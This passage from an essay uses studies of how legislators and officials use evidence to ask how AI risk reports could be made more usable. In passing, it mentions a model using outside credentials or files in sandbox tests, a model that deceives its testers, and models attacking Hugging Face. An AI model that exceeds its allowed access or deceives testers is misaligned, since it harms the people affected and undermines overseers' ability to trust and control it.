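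Engagement was measured by clicks, and people click before they read, so it doesn't show whether they understood. An aide who opened the fact sheet and closed it ten seconds later counted as engaged, but a legislator who read and understood the whole email without clicking did not. A story can also hold attention without teaching much. Someone who remembers Williams's arrest knows that facial recognition can fail, but not how often. Stories can also backfire, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found when they studied state legislators' support for childcare policies. To measure reach and understanding together, a future experiment could put three multiple-choice questions behind the link and count correct answers as a share of all the offices emailed.

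Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

### Misreading unwelcome evidence

Some politicians misread clear data because they dislike what it shows. In November 2014, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. The survey asked whether public bodies or private contractors were better at providing services. Later it showed councillors fictitious figures like these and asked which school performed better:

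| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 |
| School B | 47 | 9 |

Councillors compared two schools using figures on parent satisfaction. School A had more satisfied parents, but School B had the higher satisfaction rate, 84% compared with 77%. When the schools had these neutral names, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private contractors made no significant difference. Other councillors, chosen at random, saw the same figures for a "public school" and a "private school", and some got a similar question about road maintenance instead. With the labels, 84% to 98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures supported their views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures contradicted their views most strongly.

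Adding data did not weaken the link between councillors' views and their answers. In a further experiment on rehabilitation after injuries, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, that link was significantly stronger with five rows than with one. The published coefficients imply that accuracy rose from 77% to 92% among the strongest supporters of private provision and fell from 50% to 42% among the strongest supporters of public provision. The fall may be due to chance, so the extra rows may have helped only the people who already liked the answer. When the public provider was better, the amount of data made no significant difference.

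Members of the Danish public showed a similar bias, but politicians may be harder to correct. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians resisted attempts to reduce the bias more than the public did. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few politicians can stay credible if they deny unambiguous evidence for years.

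It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, though Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, asks whether that will last. Attitudes to AI companies may matter more than party. An official who distrusts Anthropic and one who admires it could interpret the same test result differently. A tester can check for this by naming the company in half the readers' copies and writing "Developer A" in the rest. If readers' attitudes to the company predict their answers only when its name appears, the report's wording is not the main problem.

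Clearer presentation might still help a little. The councillors had to work out the rates from raw counts, and many who liked the provider with the bigger numbers probably didn't. Printing the rates, 84% and 77%, would make this mistake less likely, although Baekgaard and colleagues did not test that. Their third experiment also gives a reason not to answer sceptics with a longer report.

### From findings to beliefs

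Officials change their minds when someone shows them research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Hjort and colleagues then told them where one randomly chosen study took place and how many children were in it, and offered them its result in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36.

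Participants who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes later, so some of the change may have faded afterwards.

Officials can also believe a result too firmly. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of two development banks and by video. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Participants gave their expectations of a programme, saw new results and then gave their expectations again. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with a standard rule for combining old and new information:

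new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate)

*k* = (uncertainty of old estimate)² ÷ [(uncertainty of old estimate)² + (uncertainty of new result)²]

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1 point. A new study finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's uncertainty is also 1 point, *k* is ½ and she should revise her estimate to 4 points. If the study's uncertainty is 3 points, *k* is 1/10 and she should revise her estimate only to 3.2 points.

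The participants gave too little weight to this distinction. They were fairly insensitive to the width of the confidence intervals, and they revised their views more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Their final ranges were 31% narrower than the rule would justify. Policymakers also started out more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

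Such readers would probably pay too little attention to an interval in an AI risk report, like the one around Anthropic's estimate that Mythos 5.2 had sped up the company's progress 1.88 times. They would notice only that the estimate was below the threshold of 2. It might be better to write that 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation came out at 2 or more. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, so "16 staff" belongs right next to the result of Anthropic's survey. But a large sample can give false reassurance, since running more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios did not make the scenarios any more like ordinary use.

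If officials hope that AI is safe, they may also react more when a risk rating falls than when it rises. This is a guess, because a legislator campaigning for regulation might do the opposite.

### From beliefs to choices

Even experienced officials struggle to judge the value of a finding. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees to read descriptions of hypothetical programmes and give the highest cost at which they would support each one. The descriptions varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered. The study had 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

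Toma and Bell measured elasticity, which is 1 if a programme with ten times the impact is valued ten times as highly. They also tried two ways of making the judgement easier. One showed two similar programmes side by side. The other provided a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, using only numbers already on the page.

| Presentation | Elasticity | Value given to ten times the impact |
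|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

An official may value a programme for reasons other than its size, so an elasticity below 1 is not always a mistake. But the aids gave no new reason to value a programme, so their effect suggests that the elasticity was low partly because the calculation was difficult.

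A risk report could copy the side-by-side layout. "Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios" is hard to judge alone but easier to judge next to the 21% for Mythos 5.1. The calculator is harder to copy because it needs numbers, and a reader can't divide the cost of a safeguard by a change from "low" to "very low".

The best evidence that research changes policy comes from the second experiment by Hjort and colleagues, which covered 1,818 Brazilian municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended, and they left with a printed brief. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32% in the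 control group. The average increase across all invited municipalities was about 4 points.

The research may not explain all of the session's effect. The session might have worked by telling some mayors that reminder letters existed, or a plain recommendation might have worked as well. But Hjort and colleagues found lasting changes in what people in the municipalities believed about the letters, and no change in another tax policy. Both findings fit their view that the evidence mattered.

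The mayors had an unusually easy choice because reminder letters were cheap and a mayor could introduce them without a vote in a national parliament. A legislator who learns that a model sometimes deceives its testers has no equally simple policy to adopt. A clearer risk report is more likely to change decisions if it comes with a small step that the reader can take alone, such as requesting the results of a specific follow-up test.

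Officials also look for information that risk reports rarely contain. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations with up to 15 kinds of information. Participants said which programme, if any, they would recommend. Each figure below is the change in the chance of a recommendation:

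| Difference between programmes | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Lower cost instead of higher | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes | 5.4 |
| 5,000 people studied instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

Participants also thought the evidence was stronger for programmes with large effects, even when it was the same. An alarming test result in a risk report could similarly make the test seem more rigorous than it was, so report writers should describe the test's quality separately. They should also give the figures before and after any change. When Spohn and colleagues expressed large effects as percentage changes instead of percentage points, support for the programmes was more than 10 points higher. A rise in risk from 0.01% to 0.03% sounds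 far worse when described as "up 200%".

Only 0.7% of the people emailed took part, and just 2.5% of those were elected, so the exact figures may not hold for legislators. The studies' results also differ on sample size, which clearly mattered to the Brazilian mayors. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials also preferred larger studies, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Perhaps the mayors noticed sample size because they saw only two facts about each study. In pilots by Spohn and colleagues, participants made similar choices whether tables had fewer than 10 items or more than 20. This counts somewhat against that explanation, though even the shorter tables probably held many more than two facts.

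### What makes a report usable

These experiments point to five things to check before publishing a report for policymakers:

- **Relevance.** The summary names a decision that the reader faces, such as a bill, a budget or a hearing.
- **Credibility.** The reader can see who checked the findings, what they had access to and what they stand to gain.
- **Perceived fairness.** People who disagree about regulation would both accept that the authors had treated their side's evidence properly. A report can be accurate and still fail this.
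- **Timing.** It arrives while the choice is still open.
- **Options and thresholds.** It sets out what the reader could do and what result would justify each step. Authors can do this without recommending one.

The evidence for this list is uneven. Spohn and colleagues tested cost and feasibility directly. The evidence for timing is only a correlation. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage with the emails from Schiff and Schiff. The evidence for options comes from Toma and Bell's survey of federal employees, whose most often named obstacles to using evidence were uncertainty about "how to turn evidence into action" and difficulty interpreting recommendations.

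The investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is a useful test of the list, because Representative Greg Casar drew on it when he decided what to ask OpenAI. The investigation was clearly relevant to that decision. Its credibility was mixed, because the investigators came from outside the company but their access was short and supervised. Stating these limits openly probably made the work seem fairer to a critic of OpenAI, but this case doesn't show how a defender of the company would have seen it.

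The investigation came too late to prevent anything but early enough for oversight. It was weakest on thresholds, so Casar still had to ask how OpenAI had applied its own Preparedness Framework to the models. If he had already known, he could have asked whether the company had followed its rules. His most pointed questions came from the investigators' statement of what they could not examine, so a clear list of limits may be the most useful part of a report for someone preparing a hearing.

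### The people who explain reports to legislators

The same information can have different effects depending on who delivers it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested this in 2016 with 81 members of a state legislature in the southern US and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A nonpartisan legislative staffer briefed some members in person. A citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who was well connected in the legislature, gave the same information to others. The study randomly assigned who briefed whom, and on which bills.

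The staffer's briefings raised members' public support for the bills by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. Lobbyists for colleges and universities also had no measurable effect in three further experiments in a northern state. Because there was only one staffer and one advocate, their personalities could explain the difference. Still, Camp and colleagues reasonably suggest that legislators find their own nonpartisan staff more credible.

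**Committee staff** therefore start with an advantage, and they know which bills are moving. A committee's knowledge can also spread to other legislators. A study described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* found that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Briefing a few committee members well could influence many votes. However, few committee staff have technical training.

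Fellows can supply technical expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Critics object that such fellowships often have links to the technology industry, according to Transformer. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute likes the programmes but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself.

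**Company briefings** come from the people who know the models best and have the most to gain. Transformer reports that last year Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. If legislators discount what lobbyists tell them, as the experiments suggest, these briefings may persuade less than critics fear. But a developer with a true and urgent warning could then have trouble getting legislators to believe it.

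**An independent office** could combine technical skill with the credibility of in-house staff. Congress had such an office, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office produced about 750 reports, or 33 a year. Committee heads requested them, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators had to approve each one, which gave both parties a reason to see the results as fair. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could get a summary.

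The closest replacement is a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The team has grown from 49 staff in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a new one would need about $100 million. Such an office can be fast enough for AI. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

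### Advisers or clearer documents

The argument for spending on advisers rather than clearer documents is that an adviser can help at every step. She can show a legislator the right page, explain it, vouch for it and connect it to a pending amendment. She can also point out what a company left out, which the company is unlikely to do in its own rewrite. Even a clear report achieves very little if nobody trusts it or it arrives after the vote.

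But advisers have to read the reports too. Plain wording helped lawyers with contracts, so it would probably help a technical adviser with a 319-page system card, and she could use the time saved to check the evidence. An office in Washington would also do little for the states, where legislators in 48 of them had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time Transformer reported the count. A part-time state legislator with no technical staff may have only the public report. A readable report also lets journalists and rival experts check what an adviser has told a legislator.

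The case for advisers seems stronger for Congress, because the experiments found obstacles to believing and acting on reports that were too large for a rewrite to remove. Small legislatures have a stronger case for clearer documents. Advisers and clearer documents rarely compete for the same money, since legislatures pay for advisers and developers pay for reports. A legislature that can afford only one adviser should still hire one, and it could also require developers to pay for testing their summaries on readers.
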